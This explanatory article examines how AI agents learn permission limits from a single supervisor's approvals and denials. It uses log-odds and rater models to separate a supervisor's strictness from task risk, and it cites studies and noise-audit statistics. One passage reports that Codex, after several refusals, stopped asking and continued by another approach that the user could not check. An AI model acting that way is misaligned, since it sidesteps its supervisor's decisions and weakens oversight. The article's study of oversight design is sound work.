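# Learning an AI agent's permitted autonomy from one supervisor: how to separate the supervisor's habits from the risk of the task

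## How an agent comes to learn its limits from a person's decisions

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a task by taking actions as well as producing text. It consists of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and ordinary software that lets it open files, run commands, send messages or spend money. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, use the term for systems that combine language models with non-AI components to call and execute external tools. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, give the example of a request to book a flight, for which the agent picks a travel reservation tool, takes the user's name and date of birth from its memory, searches for flights and pays with the user's card.

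Few people want an agent to do all of that without asking, so many agents can stop before an action, show it to a person and wait for an answer. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which users can have the coding agent do this before it writes a file, runs a command or submits a job. The AI company Anthropic reproduces one such prompt in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. The prompt gives a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command and four possible answers: yes, yes and don't ask again for that command, yes and switch to an automatic mode, or no.

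An agent's *supervisor* is the person, or the model standing in for one, who decides whether a proposed action may go ahead. A *permission decision* is a recorded approval, denial or override of one proposed action. After some weeks of work, the agent has a long record of these decisions, from which it can infer a *learned limit*, the line between actions it may take without asking and actions it must ask about.

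### What a supervisor's signals mean

Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, used a simulated delivery robot that moves between four levels of autonomy as it learns from a human authority. The robot can receive four signals: approval, disapproval, an override, or no response. Approval and disapproval answer a question the robot asks before acting. An override occurs when the person takes control while the robot is acting under supervision. If the person doesn't respond, the robot carries on, so the model treats silence as consent.

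For coding agents, a supervisor's silence is weak evidence of approval. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, and 40.2% of the survey respondents reported letting an agent run with little active monitoring. When a supervisor doesn't respond, the record doesn't show whether they were satisfied or weren't watching, which is a reason to leave silence out of the definition of a permission decision.

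Explicit answers can also be ambiguous. A denial may rule out one action or a whole approach to the task. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex then stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Claude Code lets users attach a comment to a denial and passes it to the model as the reason, but the comment is optional. Approvals are even harder to interpret. Of the practitioners who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% approve by default. Salerno and colleagues conclude that a run of approvals may come from habit, fatigue or a deadline, and that designers should not treat it as a stable preference.

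### Where agents get their limits today

The simplest arrangement is for the agent to ask for approval before each action. When Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in the early summer of 2026, ChatGPT's chat mode required explicit approval for every action covered by a permissions policy, and they found no way to grant it in advance. The user keeps full control but has to keep attending to prompts. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the point of using a faster tool.

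Standing rules determine some permissions in advance. Claude Code checks its deny rules first, then its ask rules, then its allow rules, and applies the first that matches. If a user answers a command prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again", the software turns that single approval into an allow rule for all later sessions in the same code repository. Other systems come with built-in rules. By default, an agent in *PegasusAI Studio* edits files in the user's own project directories freely but must ask before submitting each computing job.

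People seem reluctant to commit themselves to rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 35 participants without software backgrounds write four rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left them to decide on those actions case by case.

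A learned policy is trained on those case-by-case decisions. Wu and colleagues built a permission assistant that predicts whether a user would share a given piece of data with a given tool. With no history from the user it was right 66.9% of the time, and history from only one to four queries improved that by 10.8%. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) presents a coding agent that also adjusts its own autonomy. After each decision by the developer, Hedwig updates a logistic regression, a statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The inputs are 13 properties of the proposed action, including the size of the change, its security sensitivity and the number of earlier approvals and denials. Three denials on a file that defines how other programs connect to the software lead Hedwig to apply more scrutiny to such changes. Five approvals on a minor helper file reduce the scrutiny of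 that file in future sessions, so an action that needed approval in the first week may run without it in the fourth.

Some products also use a second model in place of the supervisor. Claude Code now does this by default in interactive sessions, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* page.

### The action and the person behind a denial

Hedwig is designed to fit the agent to the developer it works for. For that purpose, learning the developer's habits along with the risks of the work does no harm. But it is a mistake to treat the learned limit as a measure of the actions' risk alone, because every denial depends on both what the agent proposed and who judged it.

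Both show up in Yan's experiment. One group of 34 participants supervised a simulated day in which they had to allow or refuse each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task they had assigned. The action plainly mattered: 30 of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, while only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Yet the action did not settle the answer. When the agent proposed to read recent bank transactions, 12 participants approved and 22 refused, with the same description in front of all of them. An agent working for one of the 12 would have recorded that reading bank data is acceptable, and an agent working for one of the 22 would have recorded the opposite. (Each person judged each action once, so the split may contain some chance wavering as well as steady differences between people.)

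*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports a wider gap. Three reviewer personas, standing in for human reviewers, labelled the same 125 agent actions. The "pragmatic" persona labelled 87 of them safe, and the "cautious" one labelled 45 safe. This difference illustrates how much a reviewer's attitude to risk can change the verdicts, but it doesn't measure how much real supervisors differ.

A denial can reflect the risk of the task, the severity of the supervisor, or both. *Task risk* is how strongly an action warrants denial, regardless of who reviews it. *Severity* is a supervisor's general tendency to deny the same actions more often than others would, and its opposite is leniency.

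### Log-odds, and the example of Ana and Ben

To put task risk and severity into one formula, it helps to leave percentages for a different scale. Take a supervisor who denies 88 out of 100 proposals of some kind. The *probability* of a denial is 0.88. The *odds* compare denials with approvals, 88 to 12, or about 7.3. The *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds, here about 2. In symbols, with p for the probability:

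log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A 50% probability of denial means odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. Log-odds are positive when denial is more likely than approval and negative when it is less likely. The scale is symmetrical, so 88% is about +2 and 12% is about −2. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−x), where e is about 2.718, converts log-odds x back to a probability.

Log-odds are useful here because they have no minimum or maximum, so the sum of any amount of strictness and any amount of risk corresponds to a valid probability. Adding percentage points can give impossible results. For example, one supervisor might deny 50% of some kind of action where a colleague denies 12%. If strictness added 38 percentage points everywhere, then where the colleague denies 88%, the stricter supervisor would have to deny 126%.

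Psychometrics, the field that studies tests and the people who mark them, has used this kind of addition for decades. Its *rater models* explain each judgment by both the thing judged and the person judging. *Cognitive Diagnostic Models for Rater Effects* describes the best-known of these, the *many-facet Rasch model*, in which the log-odds of a higher mark equal the examinee's ability minus the difficulty of the step up to that mark minus the marker's severity. The model subtracts severity because it lowers marks. A model for an agent adds it instead, because the event of interest is a denial, which severity makes more likely.

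A hypothetical coding agent proposes three kinds of action: editing documentation (task risk r = −3); installing packages, which adds other people's code to the project (r = −1); and changing the database schema, the structure in which the project stores its data (r = +1). Its supervisor is either Ana, who is strict (severity s = +1), or Ben, who is lenient (s = −1). The log-odds that the supervisor denies an action are r + s.

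| Proposed action | Task risk r | Ana: r + s | Ana denies | Ben: r + s | Ben denies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation edit | −3 | −2 | 12% | −4 | 2% |
| Package install | −1 | 0 | 50% | −2 | 12% |
| Database schema change | +1 | +2 | 88% | 0 | 50% |

For package installs, Ana's sum is −1 + 1 = 0, so her odds of denying are 1 and she denies half of them. Ben's sum is −1 − 1 = −2, which gives odds of about 0.135 and a denial rate of 12%. The gap between their denial rates is about 10 percentage points for documentation and 38 for the other two. In log-odds the gap is 2 in every row, so Ana's odds of denying are always about 7.4 times Ben's.

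The table also shows that Ana denies documentation edits exactly as often as Ben denies package installs, and that she denies package installs as often as Ben denies schema changes. A 50% denial rate could come from a strict supervisor judging a moderately risky action or a lenient supervisor judging a riskier one, and an agent can't tell which from the rate alone.

### Four ways a decision can depart from task risk

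Severity is a constant shift across all cases, like Ana's +1 against Ben's −1. *Noise*, a book on human judgment by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, gives the example of a tough judge and a lenient judge in the same courthouse who sentence the same ten defendants. The tough judge's average sentence is higher.

A supervisor can also come to judge the same kind of action differently over time, which is called *drift*. For example, a teacher who marks a tall pile of essays over several days may grow milder towards the bottom. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, notes that severity tends to drift gradually, so a marker's severity in one session depends on their severity in the session before. If Ana's severity fell from +1 to 0 over a few months, her denials of package installs would fall from 50% to 27%, even though the installs had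 become no safer. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of the practitioners said they had become less careful about agents' permission requests over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that approval rates rose among people who review code written by AI agents, by 9.1 percentage points for GitHub's Copilot, although better code from the agents could account for part of such a rise.

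A *blind spot* is a kind of dangerous action that a supervisor regularly fails to recognise, however strict they are in general. A driving examiner may fail more candidates than any colleague and still never notice when a driver doesn't check over their shoulder. In the running example, Ana might not know that some packages run code during installation. She would then approve them despite her strictness, so the sum r + s would not describe her decisions about that kind of action.

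Sibony and Sunstein observe that a judge who is tough in general may be less tough on certain offences, which can reflect the judge's values rather than a failure to see the harm. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) gives an example from the scoring of AI agents, where a reviewer can be stricter than others on graded items but more lenient in flagging deal-breakers. Decisions alone may not show whether such unevenness is a considered exception or an oversight.

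The remaining kind of variation is *random inconsistency*, in which one person judges the same thing differently on two occasions for no lasting reason. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* mentions the radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days. Unlike drift, random inconsistency has no direction. The formula already allows for it, since with a 50% chance of denial, Ana may approve an install on Monday and refuse an identical one on Tuesday with r and s unchanged.

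However, some decisions look random only because the agent fails to record what they depend on. Basich and colleagues describe a robot that gets approval for half of its attempts to open closed doors. Once the robot takes the size of the door into account, it finds that the person always approves opening light doors and never heavy ones. Ana's 50% approval rate could likewise come from a rule, such as approving only packages she has heard of.

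### Strictness is not in itself an error

A severity of +1 means that Ana denies more than other supervisors would, but it does not establish whether she or they are right. Michael and Roesner point out that correct permissions depend on the user and the context. A rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines is too strict for a traveller who uses a specialist booking service and too lenient for one who never wants the details shared.

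A supervisor may be strict because their organisation requires it. If a customer has applied the configuration for HIPAA, the American law that protects health information, Claude Code starts in the mode that asks a person before most consequential actions, unless someone has chosen another mode. On team and enterprise plans, administrators can turn off automatic review for everyone. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 30.8% said they are more careful at work than on personal projects, so the same person can reasonably be stricter in one setting than in the other.

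This also makes the two terms of the formula harder to separate. If Ana's database holds patient records and Ben's holds test data, a schema change is riskier in hers, and part of her apparent severity is unrecorded task risk. Or the databases may be alike, and Ana may simply have the authority to insist on a wider margin. Her denial binds the agent in her own project either way. The reason for it matters when the agent applies the learned limit to an action she has never judged, or to a project where Ben is in charge.

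## What an agent trained by one supervisor takes in

Training a program means adjusting it until its outputs come close to a target. For an agent that learns from permission decisions, the obvious target is the supervisor's next answer. This approach is older than today's language models. *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2009) describes a learner that starts with no knowledge of its task and has one human teacher. The learner acts alone when the teacher has already demonstrated something similar and it is confident in the action it would choose. Otherwise it pauses, asks the teacher to demonstrate the correct action and adds the demonstration to its training data. The correct action is whatever the teacher does, because the goal is to imitate the teacher. If the teacher consistently demonstrates a bad habit, the learner will pick it up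 and eventually stop asking about it.

Later systems learn from approvals and denials, by quite different methods. The three below all measure success against the person who supplied the decisions.

### The cheapest level of autonomy the supervisor will accept

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design behind the delivery robot with four levels of autonomy. A *competence-aware system* combines three models. The domain model describes the surroundings, including each action's likely results and the penalty assigned to it. The autonomy model lists the robot's possible levels of autonomy and which are currently allowed for each action. The feedback model estimates how the person will respond and how much of a burden helping will be for them.

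| Level | What the person does | Signals the robot can receive |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Carries out the action | None |
| 1: verified | Answers a request before the action | Approval, disapproval |
| 2: supervised | Watches and can take over | Override, no response |
| 3: unsupervised | Nothing | None |

For each situation, the robot chooses the action and autonomy level that together have the lowest expected total cost. It carries out the action at that level, records any signal from the person and updates its feedback model. Occasionally it tries a neighbouring level that appears to have a lower expected cost. If the current settings rule that level out, it must first get the person's permission, a safeguard that Basich and colleagues call gated exploration.

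The *competence* of the system is the level it would choose if it knew the person's pattern of feedback perfectly:

competence(state, action) = the level l that minimises q(state, action, l; λ)

Here q is the expected total cost and λ is the person's true pattern of feedback. The system is *level-optimal* if it operates at its competence in every situation.

Under this definition, Ana's agent and Ben's agent can both be level-optimal while using different levels for the same action. Suppose that neither supervisor lets the agent install packages without approval, so it can either ask (level 1) or leave the installation to the supervisor (level 0). Answering a request takes one minute, and installing a package by hand takes a minute and a half. In the planning model, a denial leaves the agent where it was, free to ask again. If the answers are independent and p is the probability of a denial,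 the agent needs 1 / (1 − p) requests on average to get an approval. For Ben, p is 0.12, so an approval takes about 1.1 minutes of his time on average, which is less than installing the package himself, and level 1 is optimal. For Ana, p is 0.5, so an approval takes 2 minutes on average, and the optimal level is 0, which is no autonomy.

Basich and colleagues acknowledge that a competence-aware system is only as competent as the human authority believes it to be, and that a person who poorly understands its abilities could leave it with a lower competence. The domain model contains costs that don't depend on the person's opinion, but the designers supply this model in advance and the feedback doesn't revise it. If the designers overlooked a danger, the agent can learn of it only through the person's reactions.

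In simulation, the robot learned its competence quickly. On a fixed delivery task, it asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions in the first episode. By episode 150, after about 275 feedback signals, it had stopped asking. It carried out 87.5% of its actions unsupervised and left the rest to the person. A simulated self-driving car, which had to pass an obstacle by entering the oncoming lane, came close to 90% level-optimality with fewer than 60 signals. But the robot gets no signals when it leaves an action to the person (level 0) or acts unsupervised (level 3), so once it uses only those levels, it stops learning about the person. If the person wrongly believed that some action was safe, no later decision will correct the mistake.

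Basich and colleagues also prove that such a system converges to its competence under conditions that include the person almost always giving the same answer to the same request and their pattern of feedback not changing over time. In the follow-up paper, *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, they point out that convergence does not show how good that competence is. They add a procedure for situations in which the feedback looks random. The procedure searches for a property of the situation that the robot has been ignoring and adopts it if doing so improves predictions of the person's feedback by a set margin. On a fixed delivery task, this raised level-optimality in the states the robot visited by more than 40 percentage points.

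A new property therefore has to help predict the person. The weight of a door helps, and so would the day of the week if Ana were stricter on Fridays. The follow-up paper assumes that the person understands the robot well enough to stop any action it can't perform. If so, learning to predict the person is a good way to learn what the robot can safely do, but otherwise the robot can predict the person perfectly and still be wrong about the danger.

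### A regression fitted to one developer

Hedwig, the coding agent built by Shukla and colleagues, has a simpler learner. Its logistic regression multiplies each of the 13 properties of a proposed action by a weight and adds up the results. The sum is on the log-odds scale, and the regression converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₃x₁₃))

The x's are the properties, the w's are the weights, and a higher score favours going ahead without the developer. The designers choose the starting weights, and stochastic gradient descent adjusts them a little after each decision. In its standard form, it changes each weight in proportion to (answer − score) × property, where the answer is 1 for an approval and 0 for a denial.

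Suppose a change to a configuration file scores 0.8 and the developer refuses it. The error is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8, so the weights shift and similar changes score lower next time. An approval would have given an error of only +0.2 and a smaller shift. The calculation is the same whether the developer refused because the change was dangerous, because they were tired or because they wanted to make it themselves. (One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues prefers to carry out deletions personally, even when they are justified.)

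Some of the 13 properties, such as whether the action affects security-related files, describe the action independently of the developer. But the developer's answers adjust the weights on those properties. Over time, the weight on security comes to reflect how strongly this developer reacts to changes to those files, which may be more or less than the danger warrants.

In the running example, a regression with one input for each kind of action would learn, given enough decisions from either Ana or Ben, that supervisor's three sums r + s. It has no separate term for s, and even if it did, one supervisor's record couldn't determine its value.

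Hedwig turns the score into one of three responses. Above 0.90, the action goes ahead silently. Between 0.20 and 0.90, it goes ahead and Hedwig adds a line to a summary that the developer can inspect afterwards. Below 0.20, Hedwig stops and asks. If the score equals the predicted chance of approval, an agent trained by Ana would install packages (50%) with a note in the summary and stop for schema changes (12%). An agent trained by Ben would change the schema (50%) with only a note. Hedwig could still stop the schema change, because it checks the developer's fixed rules before the learned score and requires approval for some plans whatever the score.

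Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on invented developers. The cautious one refused every change to programming interfaces, data models and configuration and approved everything else. The permissive one approved 19 of 20 proposals. Hedwig trained on 20 decisions from each, replayed three times, and then carried out two small programming tasks with 11 write operations in total. It stopped to ask six times for the cautious developer and four times for the permissive one.

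To decide which of those interruptions were right, Shukla and colleagues gave each developer's rules to another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, and used it as a judge. Under the cautious developer's rules, four of the 11 operations needed a check-in, and Hedwig checked in on those four and two others. Under the permissive developer's rules, none did, so all four of Hedwig's interruptions counted as mistakes. The operations were the same in both cases, so only the developer's preferences changed what counted as correct. Shukla and colleagues say the four extra interruptions were deliberate, because Hedwig keeps checking in on first-time file reads and structural changes to interfaces even with trusted developers. The designers set that minimum, so a lenient developer's history can't remove it. Shukla and colleagues call the test, a single run with no real users, illustrative.

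(The published weights are hard to interpret. Shukla and colleagues say that a positive shift favours automatic approval, yet the weight on risky kinds of change rose for the cautious developer and fell for the permissive one, the reverse of what their histories should produce.)

When a developer's overall approval rate is 90% or more, Hedwig also infers that the developer prefers fewer check-ins, so it skips the approval step for low-risk plans. But an approval rate depends on what the agent proposes as well as on who answers. If half of the proposals are documentation edits and half are package installs, Ben approves about 93% of them and Ana about 69%. If an equal number of schema changes is added, Ben's rate falls to about 79%, although he is no stricter than before.

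### What an accuracy of 85.1% means

Wu and colleagues recruited 205 participants in the United States and asked them to train an imaginary personal assistant. For each piece of data the assistant might share with a tool, participants could answer "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never share". For the evaluation, they kept only the "always" and "never" answers from people who had given such answers in at least five scenarios, which left 7,563 decisions by 181 people.

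The predictor combines two methods. A language model reads the user's earlier decisions and some personal details, such as their age group and how much they value privacy. A second program, like those that recommend films, finds users with similar histories and suggests what this user would decide. Together they were 85.1% accurate.

A prediction counts as accurate if it matches the user's own choice, meaning the assistant predicted sharing when the user chose "always share" or refusal when the user chose "never share". The assistant uses other users' decisions only to guess what this user would choose, so they don't change which predictions count as correct.

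Users allowed sharing in about 69% of the 7,563 decisions, so an assistant that shared everything would have agreed with them that often. With no history from the user, the predictor agreed slightly less often, 66.9% of the time, though it identified most of the refusals. Agreement rose to 77.7% after one to four queries, which suggests that a few decisions reveal a lot about a person. But even with the full history, the predictor would have shared about 15% of the data that users had refused to share.

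Accuracy also varied widely between users, averaging 97.6% for the most predictable fifth and 69.7% for the least predictable fifth. Users whose willingness to share varied widely between areas of life were harder to predict, and for one of them accuracy was only 49.0%. Participants split almost evenly over sharing account credentials but nearly all agreed about sharing their music listening history. An assistant would therefore learn much the same limit from almost any user for data like listening history, but for data like credentials the limit would depend on who trained it.

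A user can be predictable without being careful. Wu and colleagues had their own list of the data each task required, and they included some requests for data the task didn't need. In the study, 97.0% of participants shared unneeded data at least once. When participants mistakenly thought such data was necessary, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. An assistant that predicted these users perfectly would overshare as they did.

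A program can also predict approvals accurately when the record it learns from contains very little judgment. Salerno and colleagues cite a figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. On such a record, a program that always predicted approval would be right 93% of the time without distinguishing editing documentation from deleting a database.

Matching the user is still a reasonable goal for a personal assistant. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people completing web tasks with an agent and trained models to predict when a user would step in. They found distinct styles, from people who rarely intervened to people who took over and kept control. When they built the models into working agents, users rated the agents 36.8% more useful. People evidently like an agent that anticipates when they will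 step in, but their ratings don't measure how risky its actions were.

### The same rule with two supervisors

Suppose Ana's agent and Ben's agent have each learned their supervisor's denial rates exactly, and both follow the same rule: act without asking whenever the predicted probability of a denial is below 15%.

| Proposed action | Ana's denial rate | Ana's agent | Ben's denial rate | Ben's agent |
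|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation edit | 12% | Acts unasked | 2% | Acts unasked |
| Package install | 50% | Asks | 12% | Acts unasked |
| Database schema change | 88% | Asks | 50% | Asks |

Ana's agent runs only documentation edits without asking, while Ben's also installs packages. In log-odds, 15% is ln(0.15 / 0.85), or about −1.73, so an agent acts alone when r + s is below −1.73. Task risk must therefore be below −2.73 for Ana (s = +1) and below −0.73 for Ben (s = −1). The two learned limits differ by 2, the same as the difference in severity.

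The two agents look equally good by their own supervisors' standards. Ana would have refused 12% of the documentation edits her agent makes without asking, and Ben would have refused 12% of the package installs his agent makes without asking. Because these rates are equal, no single denial-rate threshold would let both agents edit documentation freely and make both ask before installing packages.

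Real agents would have to estimate these rates from limited records. If Ana has judged 25 documentation edits and refused three, her denial rate is 12% and her agent may go ahead without asking. If she had refused one more of the 25, the rate would be 16% and the agent would have to ask, so a single refusal given in a bad mood could change what the agent may do alone. An estimate that is too low is harder to correct than one that is too high. If Ben happens to approve several installs in a row and his agent stops asking about them, it no longer collects the answers that could reveal the error.

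### Learning the annotator instead of the task

Researchers who build datasets for language models met a similar problem before coding agents existed. They pay *annotators* to write or label examples, and a few people often produce most of the data. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) tested whether models pick up the annotators' habits. It used BERT, an early language model, and three datasets with a known writer for each example. OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA contain multiple-choice questions written by 84 and 132 annotators respectively. MNLI contains about 400,000 pairs of sentences, and the task is to say whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

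Geva and colleagues added the annotator's identity to each example, which shouldn't have helped if only the task mattered. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. It also rose from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, but that gain was small enough to be chance. They then trained BERT to recognise the most productive annotators from their writing alone, which it did well for CommonsenseQA and poorly for MNLI.

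In one experiment, Geva and colleagues trained BERT on examples written by some annotators and tested it on examples written by others. For OpenBookQA, they held out five groups of five annotators in turn, and accuracy on every group was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random test set of the same size. Results for the other datasets were mixed. The held-out annotators might have written harder questions, so for the most productive annotators, the researchers moved 10% to 30% of a held-out person's examples into the training data. Accuracy on that person's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points for OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which suggests that it had been lower because the model had not been trained on that person's examples. The change was marginal for MNLI, which is far larger and has more evenly spread data.

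These annotators wrote the questions, whereas a supervisor judges actions that an agent proposes. In a closer comparison, *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3, a more recent language model, on about 147,000 ratings of existing texts by 2,614 people. The ratings covered qualities such as offensiveness, politeness and the safety of chatbot conversations. Telling the model who had given a rating improved its predictions much more than telling it the rater's age, gender, race and education. For raters absent from the training data, neither kind of information gave more than a negligible improvement over the text alone, so what the model had learned about how particular people rate didn't carry over to anyone else.

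Some researchers now deliberately train models to imitate individual people. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) describes training a separate set of added weights for each annotator to reproduce that person's labels and explanations. An agent with a single supervisor also learns to model that one person, whether or not its designers intended it.

Geva and colleagues recommend testing models on annotators who contributed nothing to the training data. That test is impossible with only one supervisor, because the test decisions come from the same person as the training decisions. An agent that has learned Ana's strictness along with the risk of the work will therefore score well on both sets.

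## Measuring how much supervisors differ

An organisation can find out how much an agent's learned limit depends on its supervisor by having other people judge the same actions. This is a *noise audit*, in which several professionals judge identical cases without consulting one another. The audit measures only how far apart the judgments are, so nobody needs to know the right answers. strategy+business reports on an audit at an insurance company, where the median difference was 55% between underwriters pricing identical policies and 43% between claims adjusters deciding payouts on identical claims.

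Collins explains in a blog post how to calculate such percentages. If one person recommends a price of $200 and another recommends $400, the $200 gap is about 67% of the $300 average. Averaging this percentage over all pairs of people gives the noise score for the case. When Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected in expert judgments, the median answer was 10%. An organisation is therefore likely to underestimate how much its supervisors differ.

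An audit of agent supervisors needs to give them all the same proposed actions, with the same descriptions and context. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer-science students with AI experience judged the same 156 scenarios, such as an agent proposing to delete a file permanently. Each student worked alone and in a different random order. They could let the agent act, have it ask for permission, have it ask for a missing fact, or refuse the action. Student A let the agent act in 73 scenarios, student B in 61 and student C in 76.

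Pochampally released each annotator's labels separately, which is less common than it should be. Pandita and Welty (2026) note in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that AI evaluations often collect three to five ratings per item without tracking who gave which rating across items. Without that information, nobody can tell a strict rater from a lenient one.

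Unclear instructions can also make someone look strict. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) asked three annotators to mark where someone should have interrupted a coding agent during a run of 56 actions. One annotator initially marked 53 of them, apparently thinking the task was to label each step. Modgil discarded those answers and clarified the instructions, and the annotator started again and marked far fewer.

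### What agreement and kappa leave out

The simplest summary of an audit is the percentage of cases on which two people agree. But two supervisors who each approve 90% of actions at random will agree on 82% of them by luck. *Cohen's kappa* adjusts for this. As *SLR-Eval* (2026) explains, it corrects the observed agreement for the agreement expected from each rater's own label frequencies:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

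A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than chance would produce. Two of Modgil's annotators flagged eight and six actions, with three in common, so they gave the same answer on 48 of the 56 actions, or 86%. Because both flagged few actions, chance would produce 78% agreement, and kappa is only 0.35. The third annotator flagged 15 actions, and the kappas with the other two were 0.09 and −0.18. Modgil notes that kappa can be near zero despite high raw agreement when one answer is much more common than the other, as approval often is in permission decisions.

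Kappa also can't distinguish severity from other kinds of disagreement. Suppose two pairs of supervisors each judge 100 actions:

| | Both approve | Only the first denies | Only the second denies | Both deny | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Pair 2 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 80% | 0.60 |

In pair 1, one supervisor is stricter, and in every disagreement that supervisor denies the action while the other allows it. In pair 2, both supervisors deny half of the actions but disagree about which ones, either because they view particular actions differently or because they are inconsistent. Both pairs have the same agreement and the same kappa.

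*Oversight Has a Capacity* used language models told to act as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict-compliance reviewer to label 125 agent actions as safe, needing approval or blocked. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.42 between the cautious and pragmatic reviewers, 0.47 between the pragmatic and compliance reviewers, and 0.71 between the cautious and compliance reviewers. Kappa for all three was 0.52, which the paper takes as evidence that there is no single correct label.

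Severity alone could produce a kappa that low, so moderate agreement is compatible with a shared view of which actions are riskier. Suppose the two personas ranked the actions in the same way but drew the line in different places, so that the 87 actions the pragmatic persona labelled safe included all 45 that the cautious one did. On the simpler question of whether an action is safe, they would agree on 83 of the 125 actions, and kappa would be 0.39.

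The direction of the disagreements is more informative. In *DelegationBench*, annotators A and C disagreed in 31 of the 156 scenarios about whether the agent should act, but C was more permissive in 17 of them and A in 14, so they were about equally strict overall. B and C disagreed in 41 scenarios, and C was more permissive in 28. B's greater strictness can explain that imbalance, but the 13 scenarios in which B was more permissive need another explanation, such as inconsistency or a different view of the particular action.

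To see the direction, an analyst needs each person's answers, not just the totals. In Yan's experiment, four actions beyond the assigned task each got approval from 12 of the 34 people who reviewed every action individually: buying travel insurance, deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions and reading private messages. If the same 12 people approved all four, the group consists of lenient and strict supervisors. If a different 12 approved each one, the participants may be equally strict but care about different things.

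### Splitting the variation into components

*Generalizability theory*, which researchers use widely in educational testing, divides the variation in a set of judgments among its sources. When every supervisor rates every action, it treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + action effect + supervisor effect + remainder

The action effect is how much riskier than average the supervisors as a group consider the action. The supervisor effect is severity, which here means a tendency to give higher risk ratings to everything. The remainder includes random inconsistency and the *interaction*, which is one supervisor's particular view of one action. Each effect's variance, which measures how widely the effect is spread, is a *variance component*.

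Suppose supervisors rate the risk of each action from 0 to 10, and the variance is 4 for actions, 1 for supervisors and 3 for the remainder. The total is 8, so half of the variance in single ratings comes from differences between actions, an eighth from differences between supervisors and three eighths from the remainder.

An analyst could get these numbers from an audit in which four supervisors each rate the same 20 actions. The remainder is what is left of each rating after subtracting the action's average and the supervisor's average. Suppose its variance is 3 and the variance of the four supervisors' averages is 1.15. Each supervisor's average covers 20 actions, so the remainder contributes 3/20 = 0.15 of the 1.15, and differences in severity contribute the other 1. Suppose also that the variance of the 20 actions' averages is 4.75. Each action's average covers four supervisors, so the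 remainder contributes 3/4 = 0.75, and differences between the actions contribute the other 4.

A *G study* estimates the variance components. A *D study* then uses them to predict how reliable an average over a given number of raters would be. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applied both methods to writing assessment. With two writing tasks and two raters, the reliability coefficient was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters.

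For a limit on what an agent may do, the relevant coefficient is *dependability*, the proportion of the variance in averaged ratings that comes from the actions. With n supervisors in the example, it is:

dependability = 4 / (4 + (1 + 3)/n) = 4 / (4 + 4/n)

The effect on a limit is easier to see with a specific action. Suppose the agent must ask about anything rated 5 or higher, and the average rating of some action across all possible supervisors would be 6. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the agent wrongly treats the action as free to take is as follows:

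| Supervisors averaged | Dependability | Chance that the action falls below 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 31% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 24% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 16% |

This is dependability for *absolute* decisions, which compare each action with a fixed line. A learned limit is such a line, so one supervisor's severity can move an action from one side to the other. If the organisation only wanted to rank actions by risk, severity wouldn't matter, because a strict supervisor raises every rating by the same amount. The formula would be 4 / (4 + 3/n), which gives 0.57 for one supervisor.

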